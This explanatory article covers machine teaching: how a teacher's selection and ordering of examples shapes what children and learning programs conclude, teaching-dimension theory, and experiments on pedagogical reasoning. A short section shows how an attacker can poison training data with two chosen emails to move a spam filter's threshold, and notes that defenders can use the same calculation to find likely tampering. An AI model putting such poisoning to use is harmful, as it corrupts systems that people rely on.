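# How a teacher's choice of examples, their order and the training environment shapes what a learner concludes

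## What does a teacher control who only chooses examples?

A person or a computer program learns from examples by drawing a general conclusion from particular cases. Usually someone or something decides which cases the learner sees, in what order, and in what surroundings it practises. Researchers call whoever or whatever makes these choices the teacher, which could be a parent, a company that assembles training data, an automatic filter or another program. These choices alone can influence what the learner concludes, even if the teacher never says what is good or true. Cognitive scientists study this effect in children, and computer scientists study it in software, including the large language models behind chatbots.

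A mother might never tell her son what boys and girls are like, or correct what he says about them, but still choose all his books and toys. For *What might books be teaching young children about gender?*, Lewis, Borkenhagen and colleagues collected 247 popular books for children of five and under, about 200,000 words in all. They measured how closely other words were associated with "she" and "girl" and with "he" and "boy". Words for family, language and art were more closely associated with the female words, and words for careers and mathematics with the male ones. These associations were stronger than in a sample of adult fiction of the same size. Online reviews that mentioned a son or a daughter also suggested that parents read books with female main characters more often to girls. The study did not test what the children came to believe, so getting from the books to a child's beliefs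 requires a model of learning.

### How examples change belief

The usual model is Bayesian. A learner begins with a hypothesis space, the set of conclusions it is able to reach. Each hypothesis h has a prior probability P(h), which expresses how plausible the learner finds it before any examples arrive. The likelihood P(d | h) is the probability of seeing the data d if h were true. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior probability, the learner's degree of belief after the examples:

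P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ the sum of the same product over all hypotheses

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that prior and likelihood multiply, so only a very large value of one can make up for a very small value of the other.

Suppose the boy's shelf holds true stories about explorers, and he considers two hypotheses: that explorers are always men, with a prior of 0.2, and that they are equally often men and women, with a prior of 0.8. A book about an explorer is certain to feature a man under the first hypothesis and has probability ½ of doing so under the second. His mother brings home three books, all about men. The likelihoods are 1 and ⅛, the products are 0.2 and 0.1, and his belief that explorers are always men rises from 0.2 to 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or two thirds. After five such books it would be about 0.89. A single book about a woman would have reduced that belief to zero,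 so his mother influenced his conclusion by leaving such a book out, even though every book she chose was accurate. The calculation assumes that the boy believes his books are a random sample of explorers' lives.

Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2010), in *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development*, describe a learner as having a fixed amount of belief, which data redistribute among the hypotheses in the learner's hypothesis space. When one hypothesis gains belief, others lose it, and a hypothesis outside the space can't gain any. If it never occurs to the boy that women explored and publishers seldom wrote about them, he won't reach that conclusion however many books about men he reads.

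Their main illustration is word learning. A child hears the invented word "fep" applied to a Dalmatian, and it might mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals in general. If three separate feps all turn out to be Dalmatians, that would be a strange coincidence under the broader meanings. When examples are drawn at random from whatever the word covers, the likelihood of a meaning is 1 divided by the number of things it covers, raised to the power of the number of examples. If 10 out of 100 dogs are Dalmatians, one example favours "Dalmatian" over "dog" by ten to one, and three examples favour it by a thousand to one. Perfors and colleagues report that adults and three- and four-year-olds behaved much like this in an experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum, generalising broadly from one example and narrowly from three. A teacher can rule out the narrow meaning by swapping one of the three Dalmatians for a terrier.

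### Selection, order and surroundings

Choosing the three dogs is example selection. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, distinguish a teacher who must pick from a pool of items, as the mother picks the explorer books from what the shop stocks, from one who can construct any item. They also distinguish an honest teacher, who, like the mother, attaches only correct labels, from a lying one, who can pair any item with any label.

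The order of the examples makes no difference in the explorer calculation, because multiplying the same factors in any order gives the same product. Zhu and colleagues call a learner unaffected by order a batch learner. Order does affect what people learn, and what programs learn if they adjust themselves a little after each example, so a teacher of either has to choose a curriculum as well as a set of examples.

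The mother sets her son's training environment when she chooses his toys. This means she determines which actions he can take and, to a degree, what results from them. A boy with bricks and no dolls produces his own experience by stacking the bricks, seeing the tower fall and stacking them differently. His mother doesn't choose any of these episodes individually.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau described this last kind of control in *Emile* (1762), his treatise on the upbringing of an imaginary boy. Instead of commanding or lecturing, the tutor arranges the surroundings so that the pupil seems to come upon each lesson by himself. Rousseau's advice is to "let him always think he is master while you are really master". He tells of another child, briefly in his care, who insisted on going for a walk alone. Rousseau got the father's consent, asked a friend to follow unseen, and let the boy go. Neighbours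 made remarks and street boys teased him, and within half an hour the friend brought him home ashamed, though nobody had forbidden anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau* says this kind of education nurtures autonomy, and the tutor does aim to raise an independent adult. Yet Rousseau also wrote that no subjection is so complete as the kind that keeps up the appearance of freedom. He knew, too, that a teacher's choice of example can misfire. He complained that children love the fox in the fable where it flatters a crow out of its cheese, although adults tell them the story as a warning against flatterers.

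### How a neural network learns from examples

Many of the learners in this field are neural networks, programs that use a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the example of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, which the network has to map to 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. The engineer supplies training pictures labelled with the right answers, along with a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss small.

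It proceeds by gradient steps. For each parameter θ, the computer works out how fast the loss L would change if θ changed slightly, then moves θ a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new θ = old θ − step size × (rate of change of L with θ)

A toy network with a single parameter θ predicts y = θx, and its loss is the squared error. It starts at θ = 0 and is trained on one example, x = 1 with y = 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to θ is −2, so a step size of 0.1 moves θ to 0.2. The next step moves it to 0.36, and further steps bring it closer to 1. A large network is trained the same way, but with vastly more parameters and usually on small batches of examples.

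Only examples in the dataset produce these pushes. Hanada noticed that automatic subtitles once handled a colleague's Indian accent but failed on his own Japanese one. He suggests that either his accent or a biased dataset may have been to blame. A biased dataset can make such a system work less well for Japanese speakers even if nobody decided that they mattered less.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its first and largest round of training, pretraining, uses large amounts of ordinary writing and produces a program that continues documents. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a strong pretrained model was given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied the correct name, then went on to write about other politicians, a gambling law and the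 rights of plant breeders.

Fine-tuning continues training from a model's existing parameters on a smaller dataset. Developers may fine-tune a model on written answers to instructions, so that it replies instead of rambling, or on preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, with one marked as better). Lambert also describes a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result.

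Bayesian terms apply loosely to neural networks. Griffiths et al. (2010) note that a hypothesis space is explicit in Bayesian inference and may be implicit in other learning algorithms. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some common training practices, such as stopping early, act like a prior over the parameters. Pretraining plays a similar role in fine-tuning, since a few gradient steps leave the model near where it began. But no one can write that prior down as a table of probabilities, as we can in the example of the boy and his explorers.

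### From bare examples to value labels

An explicit value label is a reward, rating, ranking or stated rule that shows the learner what is good in the matter being taught. Several cases fall between a bare example and such a label, and kindness to animals can illustrate them.

| What the learner gets | From a parent | In training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Bare examples | A wordless picture book of farm life | Web pages about farming |
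| Factually labelled examples | "This is a sow, and those are her piglets" | Questions about livestock with correct answers |
| Demonstrations | The parent carries a spider outdoors | Model answers about household pests, to imitate |
| Examples ranked for another purpose | Praise for the better spelled of two animal stories | Preference pairs in which the clearer answer wins |
| Examples rated on the value at issue | "That was cruel" | Preference pairs in which the kinder answer wins |

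Demonstrations carry more about values than their lack of any rating suggests. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats a demonstration and a comparison as the same sort of evidence, a choice from a set of options. In a comparison the set has two members. In a demonstration it contains everything the demonstrator could have done. If r(A) and r(B) stand for how much the teacher values two behaviours, the model gives the probability of choosing A as

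P(A) = exp(β·r(A)) ÷ [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))]

where β measures how reliably the teacher picks what she values more. With β = 1 and a difference of 1 in value, she picks the better option about 73 per cent of the time. A learner that knows this can reason backwards from the spider on the windowsill to what the parent cares about, since she could also have used a shoe. A language model in fine-tuning need not reason at all. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) describes the demonstration stage simply as training a model to mimic the examples. Whatever values shaped those examples may come along with the imitation.

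The scale could have finer steps. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes six kinds of feedback, including corrections, in which the teacher alters what the learner did. A parent who guides a child's hand to stroke the cat more gently is giving feedback that falls between a demonstration and a ranking.

Examples ranked for another purpose, such as clarity or spelling, are the hardest to place on the scale. If the clearer answer is also the kinder one in nine pairs out of ten, a preference for kindness fits nine tenths of the labels, and the learner may pick it up although no one was grading for it. A reward for correct arithmetic belongs at the same point on the scale when the question is whether the model values kindness, but it is an explicit value label when the question is whether the model values correct arithmetic.

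### What the teacher brings to the choice

Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who wants her students to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. She cannot transfer the boundaries from her mind to theirs, so she picks samples. A teacher's choice of examples depends on her own beliefs, and "the teacher's prior" can mean four different things.

The teacher's target belief is where she thinks the boundaries between rock types lie. If she mistakenly thinks slate is a sedimentary rock, she will put it on the sedimentary tray and her students will learn the same mistake, even though she labelled everything in good faith.

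The teacher's choice of samples also depends on which mistakes she expects students to make. If she doesn't consider that a student might sort by colour, she might use only dark basalt as her igneous samples. Nothing in the lesson would then contradict the rule "igneous rocks are dark", so a student could learn it and later misclassify pale granite.

A teacher's sense of what is worth showing determines which examples the learner sees. The evidence here comes from people buying children's books. In *What We Teach About Race and Gender*, Adukia, Eble and colleagues (2021) linked these purchases to surveys of political attitudes. In areas where residents held more progressive views on race and immigration, people bought books with more diverse characters. Men bought books with fewer female words and images than women did. These are correlations, and local supply may account for part of them.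 But it is clear enough how a buyer's outlook can affect which books a child has. To link books to beliefs, Adukia and colleagues cite several studies in which differences between school textbooks led to different beliefs later in life.

A teacher also relies on her picture of the learner, and Zhu and colleagues work through a small case in which that picture is wrong. The learner fits a line y = θx, but its method pulls the slope θ toward zero with strength λ, so from a single point (x, y) it arrives at θ = xy ÷ (x² + λ). The teacher wants a slope of 1 and believes that λ is 1. She shows the point (1, 2), which is too high, to offset the pull. If λ were 1, the learner would arrive at 2 ÷ 2 = 1, but the real learner has λ = 2 and arrives at ⅔. An honest teacher may not move the point off the true line, y = x, but she can choose one far out along it. The point (10, 10) brings the real learner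 to 100 ÷ 102, about 0.98.

Teachers are aware of these four things to very different degrees. The geologist can state her target but can hardly list the alternatives that never occurred to her. Zhu and colleagues describe friendly and hostile forms of deliberate steering, from a tutoring program that picks exercises to an attacker who composes emails to shift a spam filter's threshold. Much of the influence on young children seems to be unnoticed. Lewis and colleagues call popular children's books a possible "inadvertent vehicle" for stereotypes, and they cite an earlier study of 20 books for older children in which even the books meant to be nonsexist conveyed inequalities between the sexes. Lewis told the Association for Psychological Science that parents may be able to shape children's beliefs about gender through the books they choose. A parent who reads that remark and chooses different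 books is now steering deliberately. Bayes' rule has no term for this difference, so three books about male explorers leave the boy's belief at two thirds whether his mother planned the selection or took what the shop had, unless he begins to wonder why she chose them.

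## How few examples does a teacher need who knows the learner?

Machine teaching is the reverse of machine learning, in that it starts with a model and looks for data that will lead a learner to it. Zhu and colleagues compare this to sending a coded message, where the target model is the message, the examples are the code, and the learner's algorithm is a decoder that the teacher can't change. Most learning programs don't take into account that a teacher may have picked their examples. A teacher who knows how such a program works often needs only one or two examples.

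### The teacher's optimisation problem

Zhu and colleagues write the teacher's task as one optimisation with another inside it:

choose D to minimise TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η × TeachingCost(D), where θ̂ = MachineLearning(D)

D is the set of examples, and θ̂ is the model the learner learns from D. The condition after the comma stands for the learner's procedure, usually minimising a loss function, which the teacher has to take as fixed. The teaching risk measures how far θ̂ is from the target θ*, for instance as the squared distance. The teaching cost is usually the number of examples, though a teacher of people might assign a higher cost to more tiring examples. The weight η sets how much extra risk the teacher will accept to reduce the teaching cost by one unit. The teacher can also set a limit on the teaching cost and minimise the risk within it, or set an acceptable risk and minimise the teaching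 cost.

The teacher doesn't need to be able to write down the target. Someone who wants a program to extract prices from web pages may recognise a price but be unable to state a rule for identifying one. She can still measure the risk as the program's error rate on pages she has marked herself.

The cost assigned to each example can change how many the teacher should show by a good deal. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, considered a learner that thinks it equally likely that some quantity averages −¼, which is true, or +¼. The teacher may show readings between −1 and 1, and each reading of −1 multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by about 2.7. Let the risk be minus the natural logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the truth, and let each example cost 0.1. The risk plus the cost is then 0.69 with no examples, 0.41 with one,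 0.33 with two and 0.35 with three, so the teacher should stop at two, when the learner is 88 per cent convinced. If each example cost 0.5, she should show none.

### Two examples instead of a thousand

A hypothetical spam filter gives every email a score between 0 and 1 and marks it as spam if the score reaches a threshold. The right threshold is 0.3, and the filter has to learn it to within 0.001 from labelled emails.

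If the emails arrive at random, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, then n of them lie about 1/n apart. The threshold could be anywhere between the highest-scoring legitimate email and the lowest-scoring spam, so the filter needs about 1,000 emails to locate it to within about 1/1,000. It needs far fewer if it can choose which scores to have labeled. Suppose it starts with 0.5, which is labeled spam, and then tries 0.25, which is labeled legitimate. The threshold must lie between the two, so it tries the midpoint next. Each label halves the gap, and ten labels narrow it to 1/1,024.

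A teacher who knows the threshold needs two emails, a legitimate one that scores 0.2995 and a spam one that scores 0.3005. Every threshold that agrees with both lies within 0.001 of the right one. For an error of one in a million, the random learner would need about a million emails and the questioning learner 20, while the teacher would still need two. Zhu adds that children and robots may not be able to tell such similar items apart. If the effort of learning from two examples is c divided by the gap between them, the best gap in his version of the problem is c, and the teacher has to accept a less precise result.

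Two examples can also be enough when each item has many features. A support vector machine is a learner that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Given one example of each kind, it puts the boundary halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. The teacher therefore picks two points that are mirror images across the boundary she wants.

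The number of examples a teacher needs is usually compared with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of items that the learner's hypotheses can label in every possible way. Spam thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because a threshold can put any single email on either side, but no threshold can block the lower-scoring of two emails and let the higher-scoring one through. Straight lines on a sheet of paper have a VC dimension of 3, because they can divide three points in all eight ways if the points don't lie in a row, but they can't divide any four points in every possible way. Flat boundaries in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d + 1. Hu, Wu and colleagues explain in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (2017) that the VC dimension governs how many random examples a learner needs. With 1,000 features, a flat boundary's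 VC dimension is 1,001, but the teacher of a support vector machine still needs only two points.

### Teaching dimension

In 1995, Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns precisely defined the number of examples a teacher needs. Their learner keeps every hypothesis that agrees with all its examples and discards the rest. A teaching set for a hypothesis is a set of correctly labelled examples that leaves only that hypothesis. The teaching dimension of a hypothesis is the size of its smallest teaching set. The teaching dimension of a class is the largest teaching dimension of any hypothesis in it.

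*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) illustrates this with thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to 10. To teach a threshold of 9, the teacher shows that 8 falls below it and 9 does not. If all ten numbers fall below the threshold, the teacher only has to show that 10 does. No threshold needs more than two examples, so the class has a teaching dimension of 2.

Some classes that look just as simple are much harder to teach. Suppose a coin lies under one of 100 cups, or under none, and the teacher can lift cups. To teach that the coin is under cup 37, she lifts cup 37. To teach that there is no coin, she has to lift all 100, because after 99 empty cups the coin could still be under the last. This example is adapted from *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019). The teaching dimension is 100, but the VC dimension is only 1 because no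 hypothesis puts coins under two cups. Part of the gap arises because a teaching set has to identify the target exactly, while the VC dimension concerns learning that is approximately right.

When the threshold can be any number, no finite set of examples can teach it exactly. Infinitely many thresholds fit between the teacher's two emails, however close together they are, so the teaching dimension is infinite. Liu and Zhu instead count the examples needed by learners that always settle on a single hypothesis. A support vector machine, for example, picks the midpoint between the two emails, so it learns a threshold of 0.3 exactly from two emails on opposite sides of 0.3 and equally far from it.

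### What the teacher has to know about the learner

Because the number of examples needed depends on how the learner picks its hypothesis, the teacher has to know how it picks. For example, ridge regression, the line-fitting method described earlier that pulls the slope toward zero, turns a single point (x, y) into the slope xy ÷ (x² + λ). Liu and Zhu proved that a teacher who can choose both x and y freely needs only one point to teach it any nonzero slope exactly.

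Suppose the target slope is 2 and the teacher believes λ is 0.5. The table gives the slope the learner arrives at from each of three points, first if the teacher is right and then if λ is really 2.

| Point shown | On the true line y = 2x? | Slope learned if λ = 0.5 | Slope learned if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Yes | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| (1, 3) | No | 2 | 1 |
| (10, 20) | Yes | 1.99 | 1.96 |

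An ordinary true point leaves the learner well short of the target of 2. A lying teacher can offset the penalty λ by raising the point's y-value by 2λ ÷ x, which is 1 when x is 1. If an honest teacher chooses a point with a larger x instead, the learner falls short by 2λ ÷ (x² + λ), which shrinks roughly as 1 ÷ x² but never reaches zero. A hundred copies of (1, 2) would have the same effect as the single point (10, 20). Selection can therefore almost replace a false label if the teacher has an extreme enough point or can repeat a point many times. If the largest x in her pool is 3, one point brings the learner only to 1.89.

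The last column shows what happens when the teacher is wrong about the learner. The false point was worth using only because it fitted one value of λ exactly, and with another value it misses by half. The extreme true point remains almost as accurate. Zhu and colleagues note that a teacher who doesn't know λ can't teach the slope exactly with any finite set of examples, though she may be able to work out λ by testing the learner. If she shows it (1, 2), asks for a prediction at x = 1 and gets 1.33, she can calculate that λ is 0.5. Real answers are noisier, so she would need several such tests. A teacher with a class of different learners has to use the same examples for all of them, so the best she can do is choose the set that suits the average student, or the one who would otherwise do worst.

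Liu and Zhu describe the penalty as a prior that the examples have to overcome. For a support vector machine whose boundary passes through the origin, the number of examples needed to teach the exact parameters is the penalty λ times the squared length of the target vector, rounded up. If the vector has length 3, a penalty of 1 requires nine examples and a penalty of 2 requires eighteen. Teaching only the boundary's position takes one example, whatever the penalty.

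If the target lies outside the learner's hypothesis space, Zhu suggests aiming for the closest hypothesis that the learner can reach. A program that fits only straight lines through the origin can't learn the curve y = x², but its teacher can still influence which line it learns. Without a penalty, the program learns a slope of 1 from the point (1, 1) and a slope of 3 from the point (3, 9), both of which are on the curve.

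The best examples can be hard to find even when the teacher knows the learner completely. Zhu and colleagues point out that even simple versions of the teacher's problem are NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast general method for solving them.

### When teacher and learner agree on a code

A teacher who knows the learner this well might also agree on a code with it. They number the hypotheses and the items, and the teacher conveys hypothesis 37 by showing item 37, whatever its label. One example is then enough to teach any hypothesis, but the learner infers nothing from the item itself. Researchers call this collusion and want definitions of teaching that exclude it.

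Most of them use a rule that Goldman and David Mathias proposed in 1996. The labels must be true, and a learner that reaches the target from the teacher's examples must still reach it after seeing any further true examples. The numbering code breaks this rule. A learner that sees item 37 and then item 52 may find that both labels fit both hypotheses, and the code gives no way to choose between them.

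The rule allows definitions that require fewer examples than Goldman and Kearns's. Recursive teaching orders the hypotheses by difficulty. It sets aside those that take the fewest examples, counts how many the others need once the first group is gone, and repeats. With the cups, each hypothesis that names a cup takes one example. After those are gone, "no coin" is the only hypothesis left and needs none. The teacher lifts one cup if there is a coin and no cups if there isn't, so the recursive teaching dimension is 1 instead of 100. This works because the learner knows that the teacher would have lifted the right cup if there had been a coin.

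Recursive teaching does not work for many infinite hypothesis classes. Preference-based teaching avoids this problem by having the teacher and learner share a ranking of the hypotheses. The learner picks the highest-ranked hypothesis that agrees with the examples. For finite classes, both methods need the same number of examples.

Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles then asked what the smallest possible number of examples is under the Goldman–Mathias rule. Their answer is no-clash teaching, which requires only that no two hypotheses each agree with the other's teaching set. If two hypotheses did clash in this way, a learner that saw both teaching sets together would have to conclude both at once, so every scheme that obeys the rule is a no-clash scheme. If no two clash, the learner can look for a hypothesis that agrees with all the data and whose teaching set is included in the data, and it will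 never find more than one. No scheme that obeys the rule can therefore use fewer examples than the best no-clash scheme.

Suppose a guest needs to know which of two dishes, a soup and a cake, contain nuts. There are four possibilities, and one true statement can convey each of them:

- neither dish has nuts: "the soup has none"
- only the soup has nuts: "the cake has none"
- only the cake has nuts: "the cake has nuts"
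- both dishes have nuts: "the soup has nuts"

The classical and preference-based definitions both require two statements here. With m dishes they require m, and no-clash teaching requires half as many, rounded up. The scheme obeys the rule, but it still looks a lot like a code. A guest who had not learned the list in advance would hear that the soup is safe and learn nothing about the cake. Kirkpatrick and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general definition of collusion. The no-clash number is best read as the fewest examples a teacher could need with a learner that shares her conventions. A learner that takes examples at face value will need more.

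Manfred Warmuth found a class of ten hypotheses about five items for which even recursive teaching needs more examples than the VC dimension. It is the smallest such class and a useful test case.

| Number for each class | 100 cups | Two dishes | Warmuth's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Classical teaching dimension | 100 | 2 | 3 |
| Recursive or preference-based | 1 | 2 | 3 |
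| No-clash | 1 | 1 | 2 |

### Does no-clash teaching ever need more than the VC dimension?

In every column of the table, the no-clash dimension is at most the VC dimension. If that held for every class, a cooperating teacher would never need more examples than the VC dimension, which also governs how many random examples a learner needs. Nobody has found an exception, but the best general guarantee is much weaker. Hu and colleagues proved that for a finite class of VC dimension d, the recursive teaching dimension is at most about 39d², and the no-clash dimension is never larger than the recursive teaching dimension. This bound is loose. For classes of VC dimension 2 it gives about 150, although earlier work had already lowered the limit to 6 and the worst known case needs 3.

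In *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, Liu and Li (2026) announced a proof for all finite classes. Their procedure examines every pattern of labels on every group of d items. When a pattern fits only one remaining hypothesis, the procedure makes it that hypothesis's teaching set and removes the hypothesis from the pool. This repeats until the pool is empty. The proof relies on a lemma that every round finds at least one such pattern.

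The lemma is false because in Warmuth's class, every pattern of labels on any two items fits at least two of the ten hypotheses, so the procedure stalls in the first round. Since the procedure is a form of recursive teaching, its success would also have shown that recursive teaching never needs more examples than the VC dimension, but Hu and colleagues describe finite classes in which it needs five thirds of the VC dimension. The statement about no-clash teaching may still be true, since two examples are enough for Warmuth's class under that definition.

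In *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) still call the question open but settle one special case. They consider networks that can be drawn without crossing lines, such as a simple map of towns and roads. Each hypothesis consists of one town and all the towns directly connected to it, and each example is a town labelled as belonging to the hypothesis or not. Two examples are always enough, down from the previous limit of five. Deciding whether one example is enough is NP-hard.

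Researchers made progress on a closely related question, sample compression, in November 2026. In sample compression, one party sees a large set of labelled examples and passes on a few of them, sometimes with a little extra information, and the other has to recover all the labels. If the labels mark the inside of an upright rectangle, four points are enough, one for each side. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that a class of VC dimension d never requires many more than d² examples, whereas the best earlier limit grew exponentially with d. An AI system at Google found the proof on its own. The result doesn't settle the teaching question, because a teacher may use any item in the domain, while a compressor may use only those in the sample. But it shows that a small, well-chosen part of a dataset can stand in for all of it in every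 class that is learnable from random examples.

### The same calculation with a false target

The teacher's optimisation problem doesn't require θ* to be true. An attacker who tampers with training data solves the same problem for his own target, and his teaching cost is the amount he has to change, since larger changes are easier to notice. If he wants the spam filter to let through everything that scores below 0.7, he needs two emails, one scoring 0.6995 and labelled "legitimate" and one scoring 0.7005 and labelled "spam". Zhu and colleagues suggest that defenders could run the same calculation to find the parts of a dataset an attacker would most likely have altered, then send those to a human analyst.

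A teacher who wants the learner to reach a false conclusion has less influence if she labels every example correctly. Correct labels agree with the true threshold, so a learner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with the examples will never rule it out. A learner that sets its threshold midway between the scores of a legitimate email and a spam email is easier to mislead. If the teacher shows it a legitimate email that scores 0.2 and a spam email that scores 0.8, it sets its threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.3. With other correctly labelled pairs, she can put the threshold anywhere from 0.15 to just under 0.65.

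Ridge regression gives her a similar range. When the true slope is 2 and λ is 0.5, she can teach a slope of 1 by showing the true point (0.71, 1.41), and any other slope between 0 and 2 by choosing a different point on the line. To teach a slope of 3, she would have to show a false point such as (1, 4.5).

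## What does a learner conclude from knowing that examples were chosen for it?

A child in a lesson usually knows that an adult picked the examples. Unlike a spam filter, which learns only from the emails and their labels, she can also ask why he picked these examples and not others. The answer gives her extra evidence, which helps her learn faster from a good teacher but also makes it easier for a poor one to mislead her.

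### Three sampling assumptions

A learner's sampling assumption is its belief about how its examples were chosen. This belief affects the likelihood in Bayes' rule. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) compares three such assumptions.

Under weak sampling, someone picks an item at random from everything available and truthfully labels it as covered by the concept or not. Each of the n items has probability 1/n of being picked whatever the concept is, so the learner can learn from the label but not from the choice of item. Under strong sampling, someone picks at random from only the items the concept covers, so if the concept h covers |h| items, each of them has probability 1/|h|.

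The word-learning calculation with the feps assumed strong sampling. Under weak sampling, three Dalmatians would not have changed how plausible "Dalmatian" and "dog" were as meanings, because the speaker would have been equally likely to point at those three dogs under either meaning.

In pedagogical sampling, a teacher picks examples to make the learner believe the right hypothesis, so the probability of choosing an example depends on what the learner would conclude from it.

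Even infants seem to consider whether a person is choosing items or drawing them blindly. Shafto and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and Denison in which infants watched someone draw balls from a bin. An unlikely draw surprised them if the person wore a blindfold, but much less if the person could see into the bin and choose.

### Reasoning about the teacher

Shafto and colleagues describe teaching with two linked equations, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

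P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

In the first equation, a teacher who wants to convey hypothesis h picks data d with probability proportional to how strongly the learner would believe h after seeing d, raised to the power α. At α = 0 she picks at random among the true examples, and as α grows she comes closer to always picking the most helpful one. A moderate α makes sense for a teacher who is unsure how her learner thinks, since the best example for the learner she imagines may not suit the real one. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout. The second equation is Bayes' rule, with the teacher's way of choosing examples as the likelihood.

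Each equation depends on the other's result, so the calculation proceeds in rounds. Suppose a toy has a tube that squeaks and a button that either turns on a light or does nothing. The learner thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. The teacher has time for one demonstration and shows the squeak.

| What the learner assumes | Probability of a squeak if the toy only squeaks | Probability of a squeak if it also lights up | Belief in "only squeaks" |
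|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sampling: she tried a part at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Strong sampling: she picked a working function at random | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| A helpful teacher, one round | 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| A helpful teacher, two rounds | 1 | 1/6 | 6/7 |

The first round starts from the learner who assumes strong sampling. If the toy does both things, this learner would give the truth a probability of only 1/3 after a squeak, but 1 after a light, since only a toy that does both can light up. A teacher with α = 1 would therefore choose the squeak with probability 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1) = 1/4. A learner who expects this and sees a squeak gives a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4) = 4/5 that the toy only squeaks.

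In the second round, the teacher anticipates this more suspicious learner, who after a squeak would give only a 1/5 probability to the toy doing both. If the toy does both, she would now choose the squeak with probability ⅕ ÷ (⅕ + 1) = 1/6, so the learner's belief in "only squeaks" rises to 6/7. The odds in favor of "only squeaks" have gone from 2:1 to 4:1 to 6:1, and each further round adds 2 to the first number. The belief rises faster with a choosier teacher, reaching 10/11 after a single round when α = 2.

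The teacher never said that the button does nothing. The learner concludes it from the fact that she left the light out.

Shafto and colleagues repeat the calculation until further rounds change nothing, and take the result as their prediction. They don't claim that people work through these rounds in their heads. The equations can have several such end points, and some are arbitrary codes, like the one using numbered items that teaching theorists call collusion. Starting from random sampling determines which end point the calculation reaches.

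The learner's conclusion also depends on what the other person is trying to do. Shafto, Goodman and Frank, in *Learning from others*, imagine a man who says he loves squeaking and pulls the toy's tube to make it squeak. He would do that whether or not the toy had a light, so his action gives no evidence about whether it has one.

In another of their cases, Bob presses two buttons at once and a lamp comes on. The lamp might need the left button, the right button or both, and the physical evidence alone gives each possibility a probability of 1/3. If the learner knows that Bob understands the box and wants the lamp on, the probability of "both" rises to 1/2, because if one button were enough, he could have pressed just that one. If Bob is also teaching, the probability of "both" rises much further, because pressing two buttons would be a confusing way to show that the lamp needs only one.

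### Three teaching games

Shafto and colleagues tested their model in three games. In the first, 73 students saw or guessed rectangles on a square board. Eighteen began as teachers and marked two points for each of 30 rectangles, and the computer showed whether each point lay inside or outside. The model predicts that teachers will put inside points in opposite corners, because a learner who expects corners will draw the tightest rectangle around them. It also predicts that they will put outside points just beyond the edge. Adjusted for area, 87 per cent of the teachers' inside points fell in the corners and 97 per cent of their outside points lay near the edge.

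Learners who believed a teacher had picked two points inside a rectangle drew the rectangle with those points in its corners, while learners who had picked their own points did not. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups saw different points.

The second game fixed this problem. Twenty-eight students looked at 27 cards with lines between 8 and 22 millimetres long and picked three to teach someone what lengths to expect. Random draws would mostly give three medium lines, but nearly half the teachers chose a short, a medium and a long one, as the model predicts. Then 84 other people each saw three cards and rated how likely new lines were to belong to the set. Some saw a teacher's cards and others saw random ones. The researchers told half of each group that a teacher had chosen the cards and the other half that the cards were random.

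People who believed a teacher had chosen the cards accepted a narrower range of lengths, whichever cards they saw. If a teacher has already shown the extremes, a learner has little reason to expect lengths beyond them. The range was widest among people who saw a teacher's cards but thought they were random, and narrowest among people who saw random cards but thought a teacher had chosen them.

The third game gave 86 students three parts that could switch each other on. One part might control the other two, two parts might each control the third, or the parts might form a chain. Teachers chose two parts to switch on for a learner who could not see the connections. Their choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.96, 0.94 and 0.97 for the three arrangements. These fits are close, but each is based on only six possible pairs of choices.

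Some of the evidence learners saw was ambiguous. For example, someone switches on the same part twice, and all three parts come on both times. The parts could form a chain, or one part could control the other two. But a teacher with a chain in mind would have used her second turn to show the middle link, so a learner should favour the second explanation. Learners who thought a teacher had chosen the actions did favour it, and more strongly than learners who thought someone had been exploring.

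Learners who had first played the teacher matched all three of the model's predictions in the rectangle game and all four in the switching game. Learners who had not taught matched only two in each. Shafto and colleagues suggest that the former teachers could remember which examples they had used for what, so they did not need to do the reasoning. Adults apparently do not make the full inference automatically, even in a simple game.

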